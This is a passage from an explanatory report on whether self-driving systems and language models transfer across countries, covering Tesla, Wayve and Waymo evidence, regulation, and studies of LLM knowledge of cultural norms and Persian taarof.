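As of early December 2026, the committee had discussed the system at two meetings but had not voted. *Tesla FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that the next meeting had been moved from 1 December to 7 December, then to 15 December. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the agenda for that meeting is the first to mention a possible vote.

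A vote isn't certain. The Netherlands submitted a list of changes on 10 November, but the Commission wrote in a letter of 27 November that the system still needed changes to resolve safety concerns. The required changes are not public, so it is hard to judge whether the remaining concerns are about local roads, driver attention or something else.

### Is a Dutch test evidence for Finland?

Finland's transport agency, Traficom, is examining the Dutch approval but wants to know how safe the system is "particularly in Finnish conditions" (Traficom, 2026). In May, Nordic officials had asked about winter roads. The RDW tested the system in extreme weather, but heavy rain in Rotterdam is a poor test of how it would handle a road in Lapland where snow covers the lane markings.

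A Dutch test is a better guide to how some parts of the system will work in Finland than others. The sensors that check whether a driver is looking at the road should work about equally well in both countries. The ability to avoid other cars should also transfer fairly well, as it seems to have done in China. The handling of local signs and rules is less likely to transfer. In Germany, for example, a small green arrow on a plate beside a red light allows drivers to turn right after stopping. Dutch junctions don't have this sign for cars, so testing there can't show how the system responds to it.

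European countries have much more in common with each other than the United States has with China. Most of their road signs follow the same international convention, and nearly all the countries drive on the right. When Belgium recognises another European country's approval, that approval is therefore better evidence that the system will work there than American driving was for Shanghai. But small differences can still matter, as the drop in accuracy on yellow Polish warning signs showed.

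An average across several countries can hide poor results in one of them, like the missed rickshaws in the first section, so pooling data doesn't solve the problem if regulators see only the total. The RDW's published explanation refers to driving "in Europe" and doesn't give the distance or the results for each country.

The twelve countries that already allow the system could provide much better evidence. If Tesla and the RDW published how often drivers take over per 1,000 kilometres, and why, for each country and type of road, other regulators could see whether the system has more trouble in some places than in others. They could also check whether takeovers cluster around particular signs, lane markings or weather. Finland could then compare its roads with the most similar ones in the data, and separately test the system in any conditions the other countries don't have.

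## How Wayve and Waymo enter new countries

Tesla's system depends on an attentive person in the driver's seat, but a driverless taxi has to follow local rules correctly by itself. Wayve and Waymo both hope to run such taxis in several countries. Wayve, founded in Britain in 2017, trains one end-to-end model on driving data from many countries and expects it to handle cities that aren't in that data. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, prepares for one city at a time. It maps the streets, tests its cars with specialists at the wheel, and removes the specialists once it considers the cars safe enough.

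Wayve and Waymo have different strategies partly because they have different products. According to Wayve (2026), the company licenses its software to carmakers such as Nissan, whose customers will drive wherever they like. Drivers will still have to supervise the first of these cars, due in 2027. Waymo runs its own taxis and can refuse any trip that leaves its mapped area. But Wayve also plans to launch driverless taxis with Uber in more than ten markets, and those will have no driver to take over from the software.

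Waymo's software partly resembles Wayve's. Waymo (2026) describes its current system as combining the benefits of an end-to-end model with a separate safety check before the car makes a move. The clearest remaining difference is that Waymo uses a detailed map, which can record that a particular turn is illegal, while Wayve's model has to infer this on the road.

### 500 hours of American driving

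Wayve expanded to the United States in October 2024. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model had no experience of right-hand traffic and did poorly at first. Its performance improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, and 40-fold after another 400 hours. Wayve collected all 500 hours in eight weeks. The new skills included four-way stops, turning right on red and joining freeways from short ramps.

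James (2025), in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, says the result approached the British level, while EV Magazine says it reached that level. Neither article defines "performance" or gives a starting score. The measure could be the distance between takeovers, the share of test scenes the model passes, or something else. The mix of roads also matters, as it did for Tesla's safety statistics.

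Even so, the figures show how badly the first American test went. Suppose performance means the average distance between takeovers, and that it was 400 km in Britain (an invented number). If a 40-fold improvement brought the model to the British level, it started at 10 km. If the 40-fold gain came on top of the fivefold one, it started at 2 km.

This is the most informative of Wayve's results because the country was new to the model. The model did badly there without local data and recovered quickly with it, much as the prediction model in South Korea did. However, some of the recovery may have come from adapting to a different car rather than to the country. Wayve also found that a model moved to a new type of vehicle improved eightfold after 100 hours of driving in it, and it is unclear whether the American and British test cars were the same.

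### Three times better in Germany

Without any fine-tuning on German data, Wayve's model did three times as well in its first German tests as it had in its first American ones. Wayve says this is because models generalise better when their training data is more varied.

On the invented scale, three times better means 30 km between takeovers, compared with 400 km in Britain. A simpler explanation than variety is that Germans drive on the right, which the model had just spent 500 hours learning to do in the United States. Wayve could test this by training a model on Britain and Japan, which both drive on the left, and then trying it in Germany. If that model also did three times as well as the first one had in America, variety would be the better explanation.

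Wayve also found that a model trained on British and American data made smaller errors in every region, including Germany. But adding a country increases both the amount and the variety of data, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

American experience could do harm in Germany, because the model had learned to turn right on red, which is usually illegal there. A single model for both countries has to recognise which one it is in, or it will learn the kind of average described in the first section. Neither article reports how often the model tried to turn right on red in Germany, a figure that would test Wayve's approach better than an overall score.

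### Japan with 1% local data

Wayve announced similar results from Japan in October 2025. According to EVMagz, performance doubled within a month with only 1% local data. Within three months, Wayve had a model for all its markets with 2% Japanese data. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) describes the performance measure as the company's internal metric.

A percentage is hard to interpret without the total. If Wayve had trained on 100,000 hours of driving, 1% would be 1,000 hours, twice what it needed in the United States.

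The new model also improved in the other countries:

| Country | Reported gain (up to) | New score if the old one was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 275% | 3.75 |
| United States | 210% | 3.1 |
| Germany | 190% | 2.9 |
| United Kingdom | 150% | 2.5 |

Wayve presents this as a benefit of its approach, and a model that improves everywhere is useful. But a small amount of Japanese driving is unlikely to have made the model 2.5 times as good in Britain. Most of that gain probably came from general improvements, which would have helped in Japan too. Dividing 3.75 by 2.5 leaves a factor of 1.5 that is specific to Japan. This is a rough estimate, since "up to" suggests that the figures are best cases, and they may come from different tests.

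### The 90-city tour

Wayve's most public evidence is a tour in which one model drove in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving in Europe, North America and Asia, half of it in dense urban areas. Wayve's test fleet had never driven in 62% of the cities. The company had only sparse data from partners for 47% of the cities and no data for 14%, or about 13 cities.

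The model probably didn't fail completely in unfamiliar cities on the tour, since it would have been hard to drive for 10,000 hours if it kept choosing the wrong side of the road. The tour doesn't show how well the model drove, because a person was there to correct it and Wayve's written account doesn't include how often they had to. Ten thousand hours would be plenty for estimating takeover rates, and separate rates for cities with and without local data would show how much the missing data mattered.

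By February 2026, Wayve had extended the tour to more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan, and described all of the driving as zero-shot. Wayve defines the term in the usual way but applies it city by city, so it means only that Wayve didn't tune the model for a city before testing it there. The model had trained on data from more than 70 countries, so even when a city was new, the training data could have covered that country's signs, rules and driving habits.

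A city with no data can be very close to one with plenty. *Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025), a presentation by a Wayve vice-president, lists Minato in Japan as a city with no data. Minato appears to be the ward in central Tokyo, and Tokyo is one of the four places where Wayve's own fleet collects data. The streets of Minato may have been new to the model, but its training data probably included the same signs and markings from a few kilometres away.

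The extended tour included 219 cities where Wayve had no earlier local data. This is good evidence that its model can drive on streets that weren't in its training data, which matters because some planners seem to rely heavily on memorized places. To test the move to a new country, Wayve would have to leave out all its data from, say, Italy, train on the rest, and count takeovers in Milan.

### How Waymo prepares a city

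Waymo's first foreign city was Tokyo, where it started driving in April 2025. Its preparation has three stages, and each tests something different:

1. **People drive the cars.** Highways News' *Waymo driverless vehicles heading to Tokyo* describes how drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu began by driving Waymo's cars manually in seven wards. This supplies data for the map and shows whether the sensors and detectors cope with local streets. It can't test the software's decisions, because a person is making them.
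2. **The software drives and a specialist supervises.** Now the car's own actions affect what happens next, as in a closed-loop test. Takeovers reveal local rules and habits that the software gets wrong. Waymo's cars in Tokyo are at this stage, with Nihon Kotsu crew members supervising.
3. **Nobody sits at the wheel.** The car has to deal with every situation that the specialist would have handled, including getting out of the way after a mistake. Waymo has reached this stage in 15 American cities but not yet abroad.

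Waymo's plans for its next foreign cities are at different points:

| City | Side of the road | Latest reported position | Public rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Left | Software drives, taxi crew supervise | Intended for 2027 |
| London | Left | Tests with a driver at the wheel and no passengers | Waymo is seeking approval for trials |
| Munich | Right | Mapping and tests with specialist drivers, announced in August 2026 | Planned for 2027 |

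Waymo plans to open its service to Tokyo riders in 2027, subject to regulatory approval and further validation of the technology, according to its *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027 with Nihon Kotsu*. The service would start with a small fleet and grow to around 100 cars. Waymo also plans to launch in Munich in 2027, according to Holt (2026), *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) covers the preparations there. Waymo has also announced plans for Madrid and for Toronto, where it hopes to carry its first passengers in 2028.

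Waymo has published little about how it adapts to local traffic. In Waymo's March 2026 post, the chairman of the taxi app GO says that Nihon Kotsu's drivers provide the data needed to adapt the system to Tokyo. In September, Waymo wrote that its cars were navigating narrow neighbourhood roads and moving safely through dense crowds. Neither post gives takeover rates or mentions that Tokyo drives on the left, although all of Waymo's driverless experience is from right-hand traffic.

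Waymo's timetable gives some idea of how much work it thinks is necessary. If the Tokyo service opens in 2027, preparation will have taken about two years or more, whereas Wayve collected its American data in eight weeks. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because Wayve's car still needed supervision after those eight weeks, and part of Waymo's two years went on permits and setting up a taxi business. Munich may be easier in one respect, since its traffic keeps to the right.

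### What an American safety record can show

Waymo's main evidence of safety is more than 300 million kilometres of driverless travel in the United States. It reported a 93% improvement in safety in a March 2026 post, and in a September post it described its system as over 15 times safer than human drivers. Waymo didn't specify in either post which crashes these figures cover.

The transport committee of the London Assembly, an elected body that scrutinises the city's mayor, examined such claims in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). It was "unconvinced" that findings from American cities would carry over to London's complex roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, also questioned the companies' safety claims. The committee heard about cars hesitating, manoeuvring unexpectedly and interacting poorly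 with emergency services.

A crash rate is an average over many kinds of situation:

crash rate = Σ share of driving × crash rate in that situation

Moving to London changes the shares, because there are more narrow streets and fewer wide, straight ones. If that were all, Waymo could predict its British crash rate by weighting its American results differently. It can't do this for situations in which the right action has changed or that never occur in America. Suppose a car has 0.2 crashes per million kilometres in familiar situations, but 20 in unfamiliar ones, which make up 1% of its driving in London:

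0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.40 crashes per million km

The unfamiliar 1% doubles the crash rate, and no amount of further driving in Phoenix would reveal the problem.

The comparison with human drivers also changes between countries. American roads have roughly two and a half times as many deaths per kilometre as British ones. If the gap is similar for the crashes Waymo counts, a car that is 15 times safer than American drivers, and drives equally well in London, would be about six times safer than British drivers, which would still be a large benefit.

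The American record supports Waymo in two ways. The ability to avoid collisions seems to transfer well, as Tesla's results in China suggested. Waymo has also had to decide in 15 cities when to remove the specialists, so its safety record partly reflects how well it made those decisions. But all 15 cities have right-hand traffic and broadly similar rules, so the record doesn't show whether Waymo can tell when its cars are ready for a place with left-hand traffic and different rules.

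Waiting for an equally long record in Tokyo isn't practical. A hundred cars each driving 200 km a day would need about 41 years to cover 300 million kilometres. Comparing takeovers would be much quicker. If specialists take over Waymo's cars about as often in Tokyo as they did in American cities shortly before they stopped riding along, and for equally minor reasons, the American record becomes much better evidence for Tokyo. Waymo presumably has these figures, and regulators could ask for them.

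### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel both safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A vehicle travels legally if the risk of it committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act also requires official safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

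This is a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British law defines careless driving in almost the same words, as driving that falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver.

The legal half of the test depends more on the country, as the fines for Tesla drivers in China showed. The government also decides how many infractions count as "acceptably low."

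A separate part of the Act covers permits for passenger services. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for a permit to carry passengers with or without a safety driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). In London, the transport authority, Transport for London, must also consent. By 4 September, no company had completed even the first stage of applying for a permit in London.

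Wayve and Uber used an older licensing route when they began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September. Their cars have ordinary private hire licences, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, be ready to intervene and take legal responsibility for the journey. The approval covers up to 15 vehicles for a year. Passengers can travel anywhere in London except to and from the airports, a large area for a new service. But Wayve has been collecting data in London for years, so the service doesn't test how well its model works in a new country.

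### The UN regulation on automated driving

The regulation that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally No. 185, on 30 July. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. At least 13 of the 62 members would have to object, which is unlikely because the countries that voted in June were unanimous. UN News expected the regulation to enter into force within about a month, but in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an official responsible for it gave the date as January 2027.

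The regulation requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also show in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads that it follows traffic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and its *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe.

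A fixed test could hardly cover the traffic rules of 62 countries, so a safety case makes sense. But a safety case is difficult for the approving authority to assess. If a company uses evidence from Arizona to seek approval for a car that will drive in Japan, the authority has to judge how much of that evidence applies.

Other countries may then rely on the approving authority's judgement, because members can sell approved vehicles to one another without further checks. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive another country's approval must also meet the regulation's competence requirements. The British representative replied that only the approving authority must meet them. That authority therefore needs to look closely at the rules where the cars will be used, as in the dispute over the Dutch approval of Tesla's system.

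A UN approval permits the sale of a car, but a company would still need a British permit to run it as a driverless taxi, and Transport for London could still refuse its consent. The United States and China don't belong to the agreement that provides for mutual recognition, so Waymo would need an approval from a member country to use this route. China is basing its national rules on a parallel UN text and adding more detailed requirements.

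## What language models know about everyday norms around the world

A self-driving car can be programmed with local traffic law, but no government publishes a list of where people may sing, swear or kiss. So an assistant that helps someone prepare for a business dinner in Seoul or a wedding in Lagos has to learn such norms from its training data. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared the estimates of four leading models with survey data from 90 societies. The models underestimated how much the societies differ and often misjudged which ones were stricter.

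Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues had published the survey a year earlier in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). They asked 25,422 people about 15 behaviours: kissing, flirting, swearing, crying, shouting in anger, arguing, laughing, singing, talking, eating, resting, bargaining, reading a newspaper, using a mobile phone and listening to music on headphones. Each behaviour appeared in ten situations, which gave 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. Participants rated each scenario from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate).

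The 2026 team asked GPT-5 to estimate the average rating in each society for each scenario, and repeated every question five times. The scenario is the same in every society and only the right answer changes, so this tests rule shift. The team then registered two predictions based on the results and confirmed both on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

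### What it means to underestimate variation

A model can put countries in the right order and still get the differences wrong. Here are invented ratings for singing on a bus:

| Country | Survey average | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The estimates put the three countries in the right order and have the right average, but those for A and C differ by only 0.8 points when the real difference is 2. A visitor to country C who relied on them would think singing on the bus is just about acceptable there, when people mildly disapprove of it.

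Eriksson and colleagues measured this with the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely a set of numbers is spread:

spread ratio = SD of the model's estimates across societies / SD of the survey averages across societies

In the example the ratio is 0.4. The team measured the pattern separately, with the correlation between estimates and survey averages across societies. It is 1 in the example, and would be 0 if the estimates had no linear relationship to the survey. These are the real results, averaged over scenarios or societies:

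| Model | Spread ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The last column shows that the models predicted well which behaviours people in a given society find worse than others. They were much worse at predicting how societies differ. Random error in the survey averages explains little of this gap, since correcting for it raised the correlations across societies only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

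It might seem that the models just need to make the differences bigger, but that would backfire. Let s be the spread ratio and r the correlation across societies. If the overall average is right, the squared error, as a share of the true variation, is:

error = 1 + s² − 2rs

A model that gave every society the same rating would have s = 0 and an error of 1. GPT-5's average s and r give an error of about 0.98, and making its differences between societies as large as the real ones (s = 1) would raise the error to 1.46. This calculation is rough because s and r vary between scenarios, but it suggests that GPT-5's bigger problem is failing to identify which societies are stricter, and that keeping the differences small is partly a sensible way to limit the resulting error.

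GPT-5 did much better on some behaviours than others. Its average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was similar for the other three models. All four did better on behaviours that survey participants considered vulgar, even after the team allowed for how much societies disagreed. One possible reason is that people write more about foreign attitudes to kissing than to newspapers. The team treats this as provisional, partly because the survey had only 15 behaviours.

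### Results by society

The models' estimates were generally more accurate for more developed societies. Depending on the model, the average correlation across scenarios was 0.86 to 0.91 in the West and 0.76 to 0.79 in Africa.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models know more about the West, because the ratings of more developed societies were easier to guess. Those societies tended to have norms closer to the world average and to distinguish more sharply between scenarios. After the team accounted for both, most of the link with development disappeared, and for GPT-5.4 and Claude no reliable link remained. The models also captured more of what sets Asian societies apart from the average than of what sets Western ones apart, but the difference was small and uncertain.

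The survey's samples weren't nationally representative, and on average 70% of the participants in a society were students. However, asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation with the students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30, so the large share of students probably doesn't explain the poor results.

### Asking in the local language

The main test used English prompts, although the survey had used local languages. The team repeated the test with translated prompts for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the differences between societies grew but were still too small.

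Differences between countries can grow without becoming much more accurate. Claude's spread ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. The language itself may push ratings up or down, regardless of where the scenario takes place. To check this, the team asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Using each country's own language made the differences more accurate in two of the four models, but those gains were within their margins of error.

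Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful comparison because participants in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the differences between the two societies, in English or in Arabic. The use of Arabic isn't enough to determine which of the two countries a user lives in, just as the use of English isn't enough to determine whether a user lives in Nigeria or Britain.

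### The default when nobody names a country

When the prompt did not name a society, three models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States. Claude's ratings were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second.

The default was less close to Americans' actual views. When the team ranked the 90 societies by how close their survey results were to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The models therefore seem to fall back on their own somewhat inaccurate picture of American norms.

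### Possible causes

The most common explanation for such results is uneven training text. Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* that models learn mostly from English text by Western web users, so they may have learned less about other cultures and may reflect outsiders' views of them. This is plausible, but Eriksson and colleagues didn't measure how much text about each society the models were trained on. They also couldn't tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

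There is better evidence that later training makes people within a country look too similar. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real survey participants from 12 countries and asked them to predict each person's answers. Ziaei then compared the spread of the predictions with the spread of the real answers at successive stages of one model's training:

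| Stage | Spread ratio, five Western countries | Spread ratio, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| After learning from general text | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on which answers are preferred | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The gap between Western and other countries appeared when the model learned from example answers. The next stage, where a narrow group of raters could have influenced the model, slightly increased the spread in both groups. The raters' preferences therefore don't seem to be the main cause in this model, though a narrow choice of example answers could have a similar effect.

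The original model's predictions, in the first row, were right 50.3% of the time, less than the 52.6% from always giving the most common answer to each question. Much of the spread may therefore have been noise, and the row doesn't show that the model understood every country equally well. The gap was also almost absent in Qwen, another family of models.

Other evidence on feedback is less direct. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found that training models to suit users' preferences created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, although it improved performance in several languages. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, found that models playing the role of people from 18 countries wrote questions that varied less in style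 than real people's. They suggest heavy feedback training as one reason larger models did worse than a small one, but companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm this.

Language models' tendency to default to American norms is well documented, but it can't directly explain the main results, because the prompts behind those results always named a society. The models may start from American norms and adjust too little for the named society, but nobody has shown this.

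Further training on cultural data has so far only partly solved the problem. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that this training brought every model 1.7 to 11.9 points closer to the target cultures but made the models' behaviour less diverse. In *PLURAL* (2026), training separate models for different countries moved the models in the right directions but restored only part of the difference between countries.

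### Naming the country or stating the norm

Telling a model where a situation takes place helps, but stating the local norm helps more. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) showed this with 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one story set in Egypt, a dinner guest finishes all his food, although leaving a little would show appreciation. The model has to decide whether the guest's behaviour is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The best models then available judged 51% to 56% of the stories correctly when given only the country. With the relevant norm, GPT-4 reached 87.6% and two human annotators reached 95.6%.

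In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) went further and gave models false norms as well. Their test, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In an Indonesian example, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present. The true norm is that people don't open gifts immediately, and the false one is that they do. Three open models wrote advice for each scenario, and two other models judged whether it matched the true norm. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched.

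| Information given with the situation | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

The models used true norms well, but they did worse with a false norm than with no information. These false norms were relevant to the situation, unlike the irrelevant rules that did little harm in GeoDrive-Bench.

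When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' answers matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than the norms of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

### Why the models follow false norms

A model that follows a false norm may not know the true one, or it may know it and ignore it. To find out which, Arif and colleagues changed how information travels inside Llama and Gemma:

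1. Give the model a situation, its country and a false norm.
2. Let the model process the prompt, but stop the later tokens from drawing on the tokens that contain the norm. The norm is still in the prompt, but it can no longer influence the answer.
3. Compare the new advice with the original advice.
4. Repeat this with the block in only a few layers, to find where the norm has its effect.

In scenarios where a model gave the right advice when given only the country, adding a false norm cut accuracy to 25.5% for Llama and 17.6% for Gemma. Blocking the norm raised accuracy to 88.9% and 85.7%, so the models could still produce the right answer, but the false norm had overridden it. Blocking the norm helped much less in scenarios where a model's advice had been wrong before the false norm was added.

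Most of the effect came from a few middle layers, 12 to 15 of 32 in Llama and 18 to 23 of 48 in Gemma. In a related experiment, which erased the norm at different layers, all three models took in true and false norms at the same depth, so they seem to do little to check a norm against information they already store.

Qwen resisted 48% of false norms presented without a source and 91% when the user expressed doubt about the norm, but only 5% when the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs. That low rate is a problem for assistants that search the web, because an error on a travel site comes with the kind of source that the models tended to accept.

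Training on more examples of correct local behaviour made the models even more likely to follow false norms, and Llama's share of right answers fell from 17.3% to 5.7%. When the team added examples that corrected false norms, the share rose to 85.4%, and to 85.9% for countries that weren't in the training data. However, Llama then followed true norms in 86.9% of cases instead of 93.3%.

These gains probably overstate how well the model can now spot errors. With the same training, Llama gave the right advice only 70.1% of the time when told just the country, so the false norm helped it. Each false norm in the test is the opposite of the true one, so a model that recognises it as false can recommend the reverse. Mistakes on real websites can rarely be corrected this way. The test also used only English prompts and fairly small models, and larger ones may be better at resisting false norms.

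### Norms between people and norms for an AI

Some norms apply to the person asking for advice but not to the assistant. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms between people from norms between a person and an AI. For example, an assistant should know when dinner guests in Sudan are expected to arrive, but only the guests have to follow that norm. A Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth or relationships uninvited, however, could apply to the assistant's own conversation.

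People may not expect the same behavior from a machine as from a person, even when a norm could apply to both. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people care less about reciprocity with an AI and may expect it to be more deferential than a person. These expectations also differ between cultures, so a survey of how people treat one another isn't enough to determine how an assistant should treat its users. (The next section covers one such case, Persian politeness.) Which norms apply to AI systems may also change as the systems do more, since an agent that books a table can break norms through its actions as well as its words.

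The team tested Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with open-ended requests based on the norms in *NormAd*. Some requests were meant to lead the model to break a norm or encourage the user to break one. When the request didn't name a country, Gemini violated norms between people in 22% of cases, GPT-4o in 15% and Claude in 4%. The rates for norms between a person and an AI were 23%, 11% and 5%. When the request named the country, the rate for norms between people fell to 16% for Gemini, stayed the same for GPT-4o and rose to 7% for Claude.

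These figures are only a demonstration. A language model decided which norms were relevant and whether an answer violated them, and the team had not checked its decisions with human experts. The norms came from a dataset about how people treat one another, so few of them are specific to AI.

### A national average is not a culture

*NormAd* and CultureLens both take their norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and *Cultural Compass* takes its norms from *NormAd*, so agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it looks. The Atlas draws on interviews with members of each community, but it was written to explain other cultures to Australians. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas captures only the dominant view in each country.

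The survey of 90 societies avoids this problem by asking people directly, but an average can still hide disagreement. Suppose half the participants in one country rate a behaviour −0.5 and half rate it +0.5, while ratings in a second country split evenly between −2.5 and +2.5. Both countries average 0, but an assistant that called the behaviour neutral would be about right in the first and describe nobody's opinion in the second.

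In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations in which a custom conflicts with a personal preference, such as a guest who is uncomfortable taking off their shoes. Participants agreed with one another least about their own country, which may mean that people are especially aware of disagreement at home. Models could often pick the majority's choice, but they were poor at recognising which situations divided people. The best correlation with human disagreement was 0.24.

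Ziaei's results show that an accurate model can miss minority opinions. The most accurate model, which had been further trained on survey answers, reproduced only 11% of the spread of opinion in Nigeria. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, it predicted "never" for all 1,544 participants, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. A charity that used the model to plan a campaign against domestic violence would wrongly conclude that nobody needed persuading. An assistant should be able to predict that some people accept wife-beating without defending it, just as a self-driving car can predict local driving habits without copying them.

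Averages also go out of date. Eriksson and colleagues compared ratings of 120 scenarios in 26 societies with ratings from a survey about twenty years earlier, and asked the models to estimate both. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude got the direction of change right in 46% to 52% of scenarios. Always guessing that norms had become more permissive would have been right in 56%. Only Gemini did better than that, with 65%.

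### Stereotypes or one foreign default

Because averages are crude, a developer might prefer an assistant that ignores nationality and treats everyone alike. Supporters of this approach can point out that people don't want a machine to guess their views from their nationality. In *Whose Norms?*, the models were more willing to let personal preferences override custom in Western and Latin American countries than in much of Asia and the Middle East. That could reflect real differences in how strict norms are, but it could also lead an assistant to tell a young woman in Delhi to obey her family and one in Denver to do what she wants.

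Treating everyone alike doesn't make an assistant neutral. When no country was specified, the models in these tests tended to give American or other English-speaking norms, so a user in Jakarta would get foreign advice without knowing it. Generic advice can also leave out cultural detail. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and people from China, India, Iran and the United States to list the norms in film plots from those countries. The model's norms were about as accurate as people's but less specific to the culture. Generic answers can also hide stereotypes, since the model still predicted that people from a country would agree with stereotypical norms.

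Rao and colleagues propose that users should state their own values, and that models should adapt to those instead of imposing a norm. This works well for people who know what they want, but less well for a traveller who asks about gifts in Indonesia because they don't know the custom. The traveller may also have picked up a false idea of it, and CultureLens showed that a model may then repeat the mistake. But Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist false norms could also dismiss someone who correctly describes a custom of their own community.

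An assistant can avoid much of the conflict by distinguishing questions about a place from guesses about the user. When someone asks what hosts in Indonesia usually do with presents, a national norm is relevant evidence, and the assistant can add that families differ. When an Indonesian user asks how to thank a friend, nationality is a poor guide to what either of them would like, and the assistant would learn more by asking a short question. If the user says their own family opens presents straight away, the assistant has no reason to correct them.

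## Persian politeness as a test for chatbots

*Taarof* is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean their offers, refusals and compliments literally. A shopkeeper may tell a customer that the goods cost nothing and still expect payment. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes the usual pattern with food, in which a guest refuses the first two offers and accepts the third. The surveys in the previous section measured whether people approve of a behaviour, but a chatbot responding to taarof has to work out what the speaker actually wants.

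*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on taarof. In situations that called for it, the models replied correctly at most 42% of the time, about as often as people with no Iranian background.

### A driver who declines payment

In the paper's opening example, a taxi ride in Iran has ended and the driver says "Be my guest this time." A typical exchange might continue like this:

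| What happens | Literal meaning | Meaning as taarof |
|---|---|---|
| The driver calls the passenger a guest | The ride is free | The driver is being courteous and expects the fare |
| The passenger says they couldn't possibly accept | The passenger is rejecting a present | The passenger has recognised the courtesy and is returning it |
| The driver declines the money again | The driver really doesn't want it | The ritual isn't over yet |
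| The passenger insists | The passenger is ignoring a clear refusal | The passenger is doing what the driver expects |
| The driver takes the money | The driver has changed their mind | Both have shown respect, and the fare was never in doubt |

A passenger who takes the driver's first refusal of payment literally will thank the driver warmly and get out. The driver must then either lose the fare or break the ritual by asking for it.

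A friend who offers to pay for dinner may mean it rather than be practising taarof, and some people reject the ritual at the outset to invite an honest answer. Iranians judge whether an offer is sincere from the relationship, the setting and how often the other person repeats it. In Toronto, the driver's sentence would usually be sincere. This change in meaning between places is a rule shift, as with flashing headlights.

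### How the team built TaarofBench

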